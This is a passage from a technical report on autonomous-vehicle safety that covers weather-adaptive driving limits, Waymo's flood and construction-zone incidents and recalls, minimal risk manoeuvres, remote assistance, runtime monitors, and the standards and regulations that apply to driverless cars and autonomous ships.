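| Snow, clear night | 6% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On snow, the fixed envelope usually left enough distance to the vehicle ahead, but the car braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. With the controller whose model adjusted only the driving, the car also kept a generous gap but went off course in the bends, so keeping more distance does not seem to make up for an incorrect friction value.

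The comparison of single adaptations supports this for snow, where adapting only the friction succeeded in every run and adapting only the visibility succeeded in half of them. The evidence for adapting the visibility is weaker. In rain, adapting only the friction failed in one of 18 runs, and adding visibility prevented that failure. The wider gap also raised the minimum time to collision from 2.9 to 4.8 seconds. When the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed, every controller completed every run, so the longer gaps at night made no measurable difference there.

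The method succeeded in all 18 runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15% at 95% confidence, and the runs repeat only six different scenarios. The method also slows the car by about a quarter on snow. With no vehicle ahead, the car averaged 44 km/h on snow and 59 km/h on dry roads. Yang and colleagues call the reduction modest, and it does seem acceptable, since the two other controllers in that test left the lane in 12 of 18 runs on snow.

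### If the model is wrong

The model can only choose from fixed labels, and software checks that each answer has the right format, so the model cannot set an extreme speed or turn off the envelope. Its worst possible error is to wrongly label the road dry and visibility perfect, in which case the controller uses the same limits as the fixed envelope.

Those limits are still dangerous on snow. At 50 km/h, a controller that assumes a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 would allow 12 metres for braking, but the car would need 49 metres on snow with μ at 0.2. Yang and colleagues did not test wrong labels, but half of their runs with the fixed envelope on snow failed when the vehicle ahead braked, which shows roughly what a lasting mistake would do. They write that a formal safety model bounds the car's motion at all times, but a wrong label can make that bound worthless because it depends on the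 friction value.

After training on simulated images, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of test images and the surface right in 99.4%. At one answer every two seconds, it would get the surface wrong about once every six minutes. Some of these errors would only slow the car down, and errors probably cluster in ambiguous scenes. But the test images came from CARLA, the same simulator as the training images. Before this training, the model misjudged the surface in 16% of images, so it may be less accurate on streets that look different from CARLA's.

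Labels also go out of date. Counting computing time, the controller can be using an image that is almost 3.2 seconds old, and at 90 km/h the car travels about 80 metres in that time. A sensible safeguard would be to accept a lower friction value at once but a higher one only after several consistent results. The controller could also use the lower of the model's value and an estimate from the tyres. This would correct the friction value on a long stretch of snow that the model had misjudged, but not in the first few metres.

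### When the road is under water

None of the three surface labels fits a flooded street. The model would probably label it wet, and the car would slow down and drive in. Slowing helps when grip is low, but deep water also lifts the car. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers 8.5 square metres loses half the load on its tyres when the water reaches 13 centimetres up its body, and it floats at 26 centimetres until water gets in.

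On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The software had detected the hazard, so the fault was in the rule for responding to it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Antonio service in late April after floodwater swept an empty car into a creek, which appears to be the same incident.

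Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to stop the cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. This restricted the operational design domain centrally, for every car. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

A storm in Atlanta on 20 May exposed a gap in the restriction. Streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert, and Waymo uses those alerts as one of its inputs. A passenger who works for the Atlanta newspaper AJC got stuck in water three times on one trip (AJC, 2026). First, the car tried to pull over for safety in a church car park that was flooded. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the deeper of two lanes while cars in the other were getting through.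 Remote staff had to reverse it out twice.

This is one passenger's account, and Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery while "a handful" of others were delayed. Even so, the car park matters because the car ended up in the water there by trying to reach a safe place. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main. Weather controls cannot help with that kind of flood, so the car has to recognise the water and stop.

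Waymo then suspended service in several cities. It paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Semafor put the total at six cities (*Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026), and TTNews put it at five (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

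A storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents based on press reports.

At around 10:20 that morning, a robotaxi stopped in front of water spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole streets. It blocked one of the few passable lanes, and the traffic jam behind it grew. At about the same time, a passenger elsewhere in the city posted that he had been in his robotaxi for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over more than ten times, so its problems had probably begun well before 10 a.m. Both accounts come from videos and posts by the people involved, collected in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., and it was still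 paused at 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record, which also lists a car disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also describes several robotaxis causing jams before the pause. The company's reason for the pause was heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

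The evidence establishes that cars were in trouble at least 40 minutes before the pause, but not that human drivers coped better overall. At around 10:35, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater.

The cars on Oak Street and in the passenger's video stopped short of the water, which the car in April had not done. Stopping was also a mistake, but a safer one for the passengers. According to the woman who filmed it, the car on Oak Street stood in the shallowest of the flooded lanes, so it made a partly passable street harder to get through. This is a good example of why Brettin and colleagues object to treating any stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

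### Decisions for the car and for the fleet

A car decides within seconds how fast to drive, which lane to take and whether to stop, based mainly on its own sensors. The operator decides over minutes or days how many cars to send out, which streets to close to them and when to suspend the service, and can use forecasts, flood alerts and reports from every car. In April the car detected the water but made the wrong decision about it. In Atlanta the operator's alerts came too late, and the passenger's car did not compensate for the delay. In San Francisco the operator knew about the storm but kept some cars on the road in conditions they could not handle.

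Reducing the fleet was a weak response to this kind of risk. Suppose each car has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in any hour of a storm. Cutting the number of cars on the road from 400 to 200 reduces the average number that get stuck each hour from two to one, but it doesn't change each passenger's risk. Although a smaller fleet disrupts traffic less and leaves more remote staff for each car, only closing the dangerous streets or stopping the service lowers the risk of a trip.

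Remote help also runs short in a storm, because all the cars need it at once. The San Francisco passenger could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling. If 300 cars each stopped every nine minutes, roughly as often as his did, and an operator took three minutes to resolve each stop, an average of 100 operators would be busy at any moment. If each car needed help only once a day, the average would be less than one. A car's fallback plan for a flood should therefore not depend on a person answering quickly.

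Like a car in thickening fog, an operator has to look ahead because stopping takes time. If the last passengers need half an hour to finish their trips and the cars need another half hour to return to the depot, a pause at 11 a.m. clears the streets only at noon. Waymo has sometimes acted early, on warnings or forecasts. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that the company stopped its San Francisco service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. Five days after the November flood, it went further and paused service from 4 a.m. because of forecasts of storms and exceptionally high tides. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) adds that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

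Pausing service on a forecast is the safest option when the cars still handle floods badly, and its main drawback is the rides lost to false alarms. It also does not fix the cars. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concern closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A fleet that stays in the depot during the worst storms also drives no miles in them, so its low crash rate per mile is weak evidence of how its cars would handle such weather.

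## What happens when it meets an obstacle or event that nobody foresaw?

A risk model covers only the hazards its designers listed. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car whose bow-tie diagram lists stopped vehicles and pedestrians as threats but not fallen loads. ReSonAte's estimated collision rate does not change, because its formula has no term for fallen loads.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which no component has broken, such as those caused by software misjudging an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

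| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a dry, clear road | A stopped vehicle in rain that weakens the radar |
| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody tested but the car passes without trouble | An animal whose path the software predicts wrongly |

A scenario can move within this table. Kangaroos were an unknown hazard for Volvo's system until the company tested it in Australia, which made them a known hazard. Better software could make them a known scenario that is not hazardous. Developers have to discover unknown hazards before they can work on them, and finding them by driving takes a very long time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that validating highway driving could take more than 6.6 billion kilometres, about fifteen times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

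"Known" here means known to the engineers. They all know that lanes can be closed, but a car that does not recognise a particular closure will still drive into it.

### Responses that need no list

A car can avoid a mattress without identifying it. The software divides the road around the car into small cells and estimates for each one whether something is in it. Every lidar reading updates the odds:

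new odds = old odds × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the cell contains an object, given that reading alone. If the odds start even and three independent readings each have p = 0.7, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of 93%. The calculation uses no object classes, so a mattress, a kangaroo and a ladder all count as obstacles.

The method can both raise false alarms and miss real hazards. A cloud of steam can fill a cell and make the car brake unnecessarily. An open manhole may not register, because it contains no object. A closed lane is harder still, because the car has to recognise that the cones mean it should stay out. If the cones stand 15 metres apart, nearly all of the lane is empty, and a car that considers only objects could drive between them.

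The car can also slow down when its uncertainty is high. The speed formula from the section on weather works here if R is the length of road that the sensors have confirmed as clear. If a parked lorry limits that to 20 metres on a dry road, a car with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² should drive no faster than 49 km/h. This protects the car from whatever is behind the lorry, but only if it detects that its view ends there.

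The last resort is to stop.

### When stopping is the danger

The standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the car there. Brettin and colleagues distinguish this condition from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable, since the best stop available may still be too dangerous.

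Suppose a car on a freeway brakes at 7 m/s² from 100 km/h. A driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. When the second car starts braking, the gap has shrunk to 22 metres and that car is travelling 38 km/h faster than the one ahead. Equal braking keeps the difference in speed constant, so the cars collide about two seconds later. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, an attentive driver behind can avoid it, but the first car needs 129 metres to stop instead of 55, and it may not have that much room. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They found that rear-end collisions were likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

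A car that has stopped in a traffic lane can still be hit. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers approach the car in ten minutes. If one driver in 100,000 notices it too late, the chance of a collision in those ten minutes is 0.2%, falling to 0.04% if help arrives in two minutes. Driving slowly to an exit or to a wide shoulder a kilometre further on can therefore be better than stopping immediately, provided the car can still get there.

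A stop can also cause harm without a crash. A robotaxi that halts across a fire station's exit has reached a stable, stopped condition, and its passengers are safe, but the fire engine cannot leave. The SAE definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so engineers have to add blocking emergency vehicles as a separate harm.

That addition can conflict with other rules. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests, but does not prove, that a rule for getting out of the way overrode the rule for waiting for the bus.

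### If the connection fails

A car that has stopped, or whose software cannot determine how to proceed, can send a person a request for help. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, such as a path around a blocked lane, and the car's software still drives. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. With a quarter-second delay, a car at 50 km/h is already 3.5 metres beyond the position the remote driver sees.

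The May 2026 proposal by Brettin and colleagues starts from a common use of remote driving, in which an operator guides an automated car through a construction site that its software cannot handle, then returns control. If the connection fails halfway, only that software is left to drive the car. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

Their rule about minimal risk manoeuvres, mentioned in the section on weather, would therefore allow remote driving and assistance only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition without the connection. The car could use a separate system built only for stopping safely. In their example, the automated system drives on motorways at up to 80 km/h in dry weather. A remote operator can take over in rain because the car can still stop safely by itself. It cannot do so in snow, so nobody may drive it then, and an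 authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

Under this rule, a lost connection interrupts the trip but should not endanger anyone. This is important because manufacturers do not control the masts or traffic of mobile networks and so cannot guarantee a connection. However, the rule also means that remote driving can no longer help a car through every situation its software cannot handle, as companies often present it as doing. It is also difficult to build a system that can stop safely among workers, barriers and traffic without a human to fall back on. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to highly automated driving. They suggest that exceptions to the rule might be justified when the alternative is worse, as in a rescue after a natural disaster.

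The proposal is based on reasoning, not an experiment. One of its four authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, although the rule would restrict that business. The reasoning seems sound to the extent that construction sites are where cars most need help.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Aslam and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology presented the Connected Dependability Cage in April 2026. It uses two monitors to detect when a car needs help and links them to a remote control centre.

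The function monitor compares the objects that several learned perception models detect. It checks only a zone around the car whose size depends on speed, steering and braking distance, so that mismatches on distant objects do not cause alarms. If the detected classes, distances or sizes differ by more than the limit set by a hazard analysis, the car excludes the deviating model or stops.

The anomaly monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the image does not, the car should switch to a fallback that uses lidar and fixed rules. The fallback groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

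Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor in one staged scene, using a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first scene, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, and the lidar model assigned it no vehicle class. When the box came within the zone, the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was right because the box was a real obstacle, but comparing the two models could not establish which was wrong, since a majority vote needs at least three.

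In the second scene, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position. The anomaly monitor triggered an emergency stop and a recording. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer triggered a stop.

The lack of an alarm is an improvement only if the ordinary driving software now stops for the person, but Aslam and colleagues do not report what the car did next. Success on a scene like the recorded one also does not show that the model would recognise a different person lying on a different road.

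The tests did not include the switch to the lidar fallback, which might not have helped here because a person lying flat does not resemble an upright cylinder. The fallback would have to treat any cluster of points in the car's path as an obstacle, even one that fits none of its shapes. Two staged scenes are far too few to estimate how often the monitors miss something or stop the car unnecessarily.

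### What the remote staff see

In the Clausthal control centre, the operator sees live camera images and lidar points, the objects that each perception model has detected, and a heat map of the unfamiliar parts of the image. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send somebody to it. The car's software gets control back only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

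The operator sees only a small part of what the sensors record. Aslam and colleagues estimate that a Waymo car produces 426 gigabytes of data per kilometre at 24 km/h, or about 2.8 gigabytes a second. A 20-megabit-per-second mobile connection could carry less than a thousandth of that.

Remote operators also need time to understand a scene if they weren't watching when it began. If an operator takes ten seconds to understand it and five more to decide what to do, a car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. These times are assumptions, and a police officer's gestures may take longer to interpret than a parked van. Because of this delay, the car has to handle the first seconds alone, and remote staff are useful mainly for deciding how it should continue.

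A good display can shorten the wait by showing why the car stopped. For the box, it could show the two contradictory results side by side and prompt the operator to say whether the lane is blocked. The raw camera image should stay visible, because an operator who sees only the label "truck" may accept it.

### When every car calls at once

A power cut, like a storm, can make all the cars need remote help at once. Suppose one turns off the traffic lights in a district with 200 robotaxis, and each car asks for help after every three minutes of driving. If a request takes an operator two minutes, 20 operators can resolve ten a minute, so each car gets help only once every 20 minutes. In that time, it drives for three minutes, waits at a junction for 15 and gets help for two. The waiting cars also block the junctions for everyone else.

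San Francisco had a power cut in December 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo's cars had to leave the road during it because their software could not operate without working traffic signals. That explanation is too brief to show how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from slow remote help. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiring more remote operators would not fix software that handles unlit signals badly.

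A power cut may also disable mobile masts, which weakens remote help just as more cars ask for it. An operator can reduce the load by sending one instruction to the whole district, such as telling all 200 cars to treat dark signals as all-way stops. This works only if the cars can follow the rule without asking for help at each junction.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Autonomous vehicles can mishandle even a familiar hazard such as freeway construction. Waymo's robotaxis entered freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes how the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into work zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo's Field Safety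 Committee began meeting on 20 April about an event on 11 April and five others, according to Neowin.

Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. From 16 June it installed software meant to detect when a car is in a construction zone and keep it from entering one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

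The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice that lists at least eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, by the same account, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cites three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These may be the same three cars. If so, the accounts differ on whether the cars entered before or after the update, and therefore on whether the update failed.

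On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

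Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy for it. The other concerns people who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed a software update for it on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026).

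### Which step failed?

A hazard missing from the hazard list is the least likely explanation for the freeway cases, because construction zones are an obvious hazard and these had signs. The exact problem was also known after the April reviews, yet vehicles entered construction zones seven more times in May.

The June recall report gives two causes. Some cars failed to detect the closed zone. In other cases the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other" freeway hazards, according to the report as quoted in *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. This suggests a fault in the risk estimate or in the rule that weighs one risk against another.

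An invented example shows how such a mistake can arise. A car is driving beside a coned-off lane and approaches slow, merging traffic. The software estimates a collision probability of 0.2% if the car stays in the open lane and 0.01% if it moves into the closed one, where it detects no vehicles, so it chooses the closed lane. But the second estimate omits the workers and lorries beyond the next bend, which raise the true probability to 1%. The hazard list may well have included both merging traffic and construction zones, but no scenario in which a car enters a construction zone to avoid merging traffic.

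Other incidents went wrong at different points.

| Incident | Did the car detect the situation? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones, April and May | Not always | It missed the closure or gave other hazards priority |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Not properly | It failed to recognise and avoid the lane |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, until something hid the officer | It did not stay stopped |
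| School buses | Yes, it stopped or was stopping | It set off again too early |
| Flooded road, April | Yes | It slowed down but drove on |

In the last three cases, a better detector of unfamiliar scenes would have made little difference, because the car had already responded to the situation. In the officer's case, the instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the camera, so the software should remember it until the officer or a remote operator cancels it.

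The response also failed once the freeway cars were inside the zones, because they kept driving at speed. A fallback for this situation would slow the car and look for a safe way out, regardless of why it entered. For planned closures, Waymo could also remove the affected ramps from its maps, which would guard against both causes. It cannot do that in time when a crash closes the road.

### Fewer injuries and a freeway ban

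According to company figures that Sataua reports, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

There could be a serious problem on freeways despite these results. The average covers so many miles that a new danger on a small part of the network would hardly change it. The 82% reduction and the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided imply about 1,025 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, so ten more in construction zones would lower the reduction only to 81%. The figures also end before the autumn incidents, and Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

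Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane entries behind the November recall. Eleven entries are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision probability as high as 24% per entry. With workers on the road, that uncertainty seems a good enough reason to stop the service until there is a remedy.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Those miles may not reflect later improvements or new faults. The injury figures are still strong evidence that the fleet as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but they are no reason to expect that a particular fault is gone.

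### Feeding an incident back into the analysis

An incident should change the hazard analysis as well as the software. In STPA, engineers would record the construction-zone entries as an unsafe command to enter a ramp or lane closed by a sign or cones. They would then write two loss scenarios, one in which the car does not recognise the closure and one in which it does but ranks the closure below other hazards. The first calls for better detection and a check against published closures. For the second, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the planned path crosses a line of cones that the perception system has already detected.

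Engineers also need variations of the event, such as a missing sign, a cone that has fallen over or a closure at night in rain. They should keep some of these for testing only. Otherwise they may correct the system's behavior in the recorded scenes and leave the general fault in place.

Deploying a software update doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is re-examining Waymo's school-bus remedy because most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

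Showing that a repair works takes time. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in about 50 days, or 0.26 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that an update has made these entries ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 115 days without one, assuming its cars drive as much on freeways and pass as many closures per day as before. An operator should not use a driverless service to collect that evidence. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene before a car reaches the cones, and engineers can count those interventions as entries.

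### Checking an unchanged model for surprises

Comparing predicted with actual crashes, as described earlier, is a fair test only if engineers do not revise the risk model after each incident to fit what happened. They can keep an unchanged copy for the comparison. Suppose a copy from June predicted one closed-lane entry a month for the whole fleet, or 1.2 for the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. If that prediction were right, the probability of five or more entries would be 0.8%, and the probability of eight or more would be about 1 in 27,000. A check that raises an alarm when this probability falls below 1% would have done so by the fifth entry at the latest. The prediction has to account for how much the fleet drives on freeways, since more freeway driving would itself produce more entries.

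This comparison works for events that the model includes. For the others, engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that ecologists also use to judge how many species they have yet to find. The probability that the next event is of a new kind is approximately

n₁/N

where N is the number of events so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If remote staff have logged 2,000 requests for help and 30 of the causes appear only once, about 1.5% of future requests will have a cause that is not in the log.

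If that share rises after the company starts freeway trips or enters a new city, the cars are meeting situations that the old list does not cover, and the company has a reason to expand more slowly. The estimate depends on how finely the staff sort the causes. It also does not account for severity, since a police traffic break and an oddly parked trailer each count as one new kind of event, so somebody still has to read the reports to judge how serious each event was.

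## What do standards and regulators require?

Rules for autonomous machines can require any of three things: that engineers analyse hazards before deployment, that the machine detect during operation when it has left its operational design domain, and that it estimate its current risk as it operates. Nearly all the rules below require the hazard analysis, and the binding ones for driverless vehicles generally also require the vehicle to detect when it has left its domain. None requires the risk estimate, so a car could comply using fixed thresholds, without ever calculating a collision rate the way ReSonAte does.

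### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

No law directly requires carmakers to follow the standards in this table, but the standards gain force through contracts, courts and approval authorities. Schneider and colleagues explain that in the EU, a product can be presumed to comply with the corresponding law if its manufacturer follows a harmonised standard.

| Standard | Edition | Analysis before deployment | During operation |
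|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Detect faults and reach a safe state in time |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards without a fault, such as a misjudged scene | Watch vehicles in service for new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors of learned components, including flaws in their training data | Monitor the learned components |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Measure whether the claims in the case still hold |

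ISO 26262 includes a risk calculation, but engineers do it only once. They rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure (how often the situation occurs, up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people can hardly avoid the harm). When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A sum of 7 gives level A, the least demanding, and a sum of 10 gives level D.

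Suppose a fault makes a driverless car overestimate its grip, which is dangerous only on ice. Engineers might rate severity at 3, controllability at 3 and exposure at 2, because icy roads are rare. The sum is 8, which is level B. This rating is a sensible basis for deciding how rigorously to develop the software, since it reflects the car's whole life. But once the car is on ice, the rarity of ice no longer reduces the danger, and the rating can't be used to decide how fast the car should drive.

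### Binding rules in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. It covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and automated parking. The manufacturer must supply a hazard analysis, for which it may use STPA, fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis (which starts from the ways each component can fail). The approval authority then spot-checks the safety argument and tests the vehicle.

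The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings, and respond when it no longer meets the conditions of its domain. It must also anticipate leaving the domain, for example as fog thickens. At the boundary it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, braking at no more than 4 m/s² unless a severe failure requires more. Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes 96 metres, but the gentler braking makes a rear-end collision less likely. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. This prevents a car with mud on its camera from repeatedly handing control back to the network while the camera is still blocked.

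The list of conditions does not name standing water or road grip, so a manufacturer that worked through it item by item could overlook a flooded street. However, the list is not exhaustive, and a separate clause gives slowing down for rain and snow as an example of an appropriate response.

Some clauses come close to requiring a risk estimate. The vehicle must detect the risk of a collision and "adapt its behaviour in line with safety risks". A time-to-collision threshold could probably satisfy both requirements, because neither specifies a probability or a severity. The vehicle must also record the reason, time and place of events such as emergency manoeuvres. It need not record an estimated risk, so an authority could not use these records alone to check whether a manufacturer's risk estimates are calibrated.

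The European Commission requires evidence that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario test can be much harder to pass. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would not be enough if its cars were more dangerous than human drivers around closed freeway lanes.

The EU's small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles per type each year, so a fleet the size of Waymo's would take three years to register. The European Commission is preparing to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with obstacles in its path. This is realistic in a car park, where a car can stop within a few metres.

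### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two texts that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. In late 2026, neither was yet binding on manufacturers everywhere.

UN Regulation 185 provides for participating countries to recognise each other's type approvals. Under a notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects this to happen in January 2027.

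Global Technical Regulation 26 is the parallel text for countries with other approval systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

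Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that they set no single performance limit. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it depends heavily on how well authorities can judge a long technical argument. A draft guide, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains how to structure a safety case and which events to report, but adds no obligations.

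If an automated driving system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. By contrast, the UN rule on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, accepts that they may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, because the driver remains in control.

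According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has asked for permission to amend both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Duties of operators

Type approval concerns the vehicle, while other laws apply to the company that runs it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars. A manufacturer has to declare the operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. It also needs a communication link to the car and a way for the car to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. The department can restrict a permit when it finds a danger, as it did with the freeway ban. Under Assembly Bill 1777, emergency officials can also tell an operator to keep its fleet out of an area, and the operator has two minutes to pass that instruction to its cars. This would help in a flood once officials know about the flooding.

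Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 2021. The vehicle must detect when it reaches its limits and then put itself into a minimal risk condition. The owner must appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance adds a check before each day's operation and a full inspection every 90 days. An authority must also approve the area where the vehicle will drive. None of these legal requirements depends on a calculated risk.

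The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes one company responsible for how the vehicle drives and requires a licensed operator for journeys without a responsible person on board. The Act is law, but most of its detailed duties depend on further regulations. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

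### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in 2026 as Resolution MSC.595(111). The code is voluntary, but the IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as goal-based, meaning that it specifies the performance to achieve and leaves the technical solution open.

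The code calls for a risk assessment of the ship's intended operation. It also uses an operational envelope, the maritime counterpart of the operational design domain, to define the conditions and modes of control for which the ship is suitable. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state prepared in advance. A car's fallback is usually to stop, but a ship without power drifts. A ship can hold position only if its thrusters work and can anchor only where the water is shallow enough, so the right fallback can change several times on one voyage.

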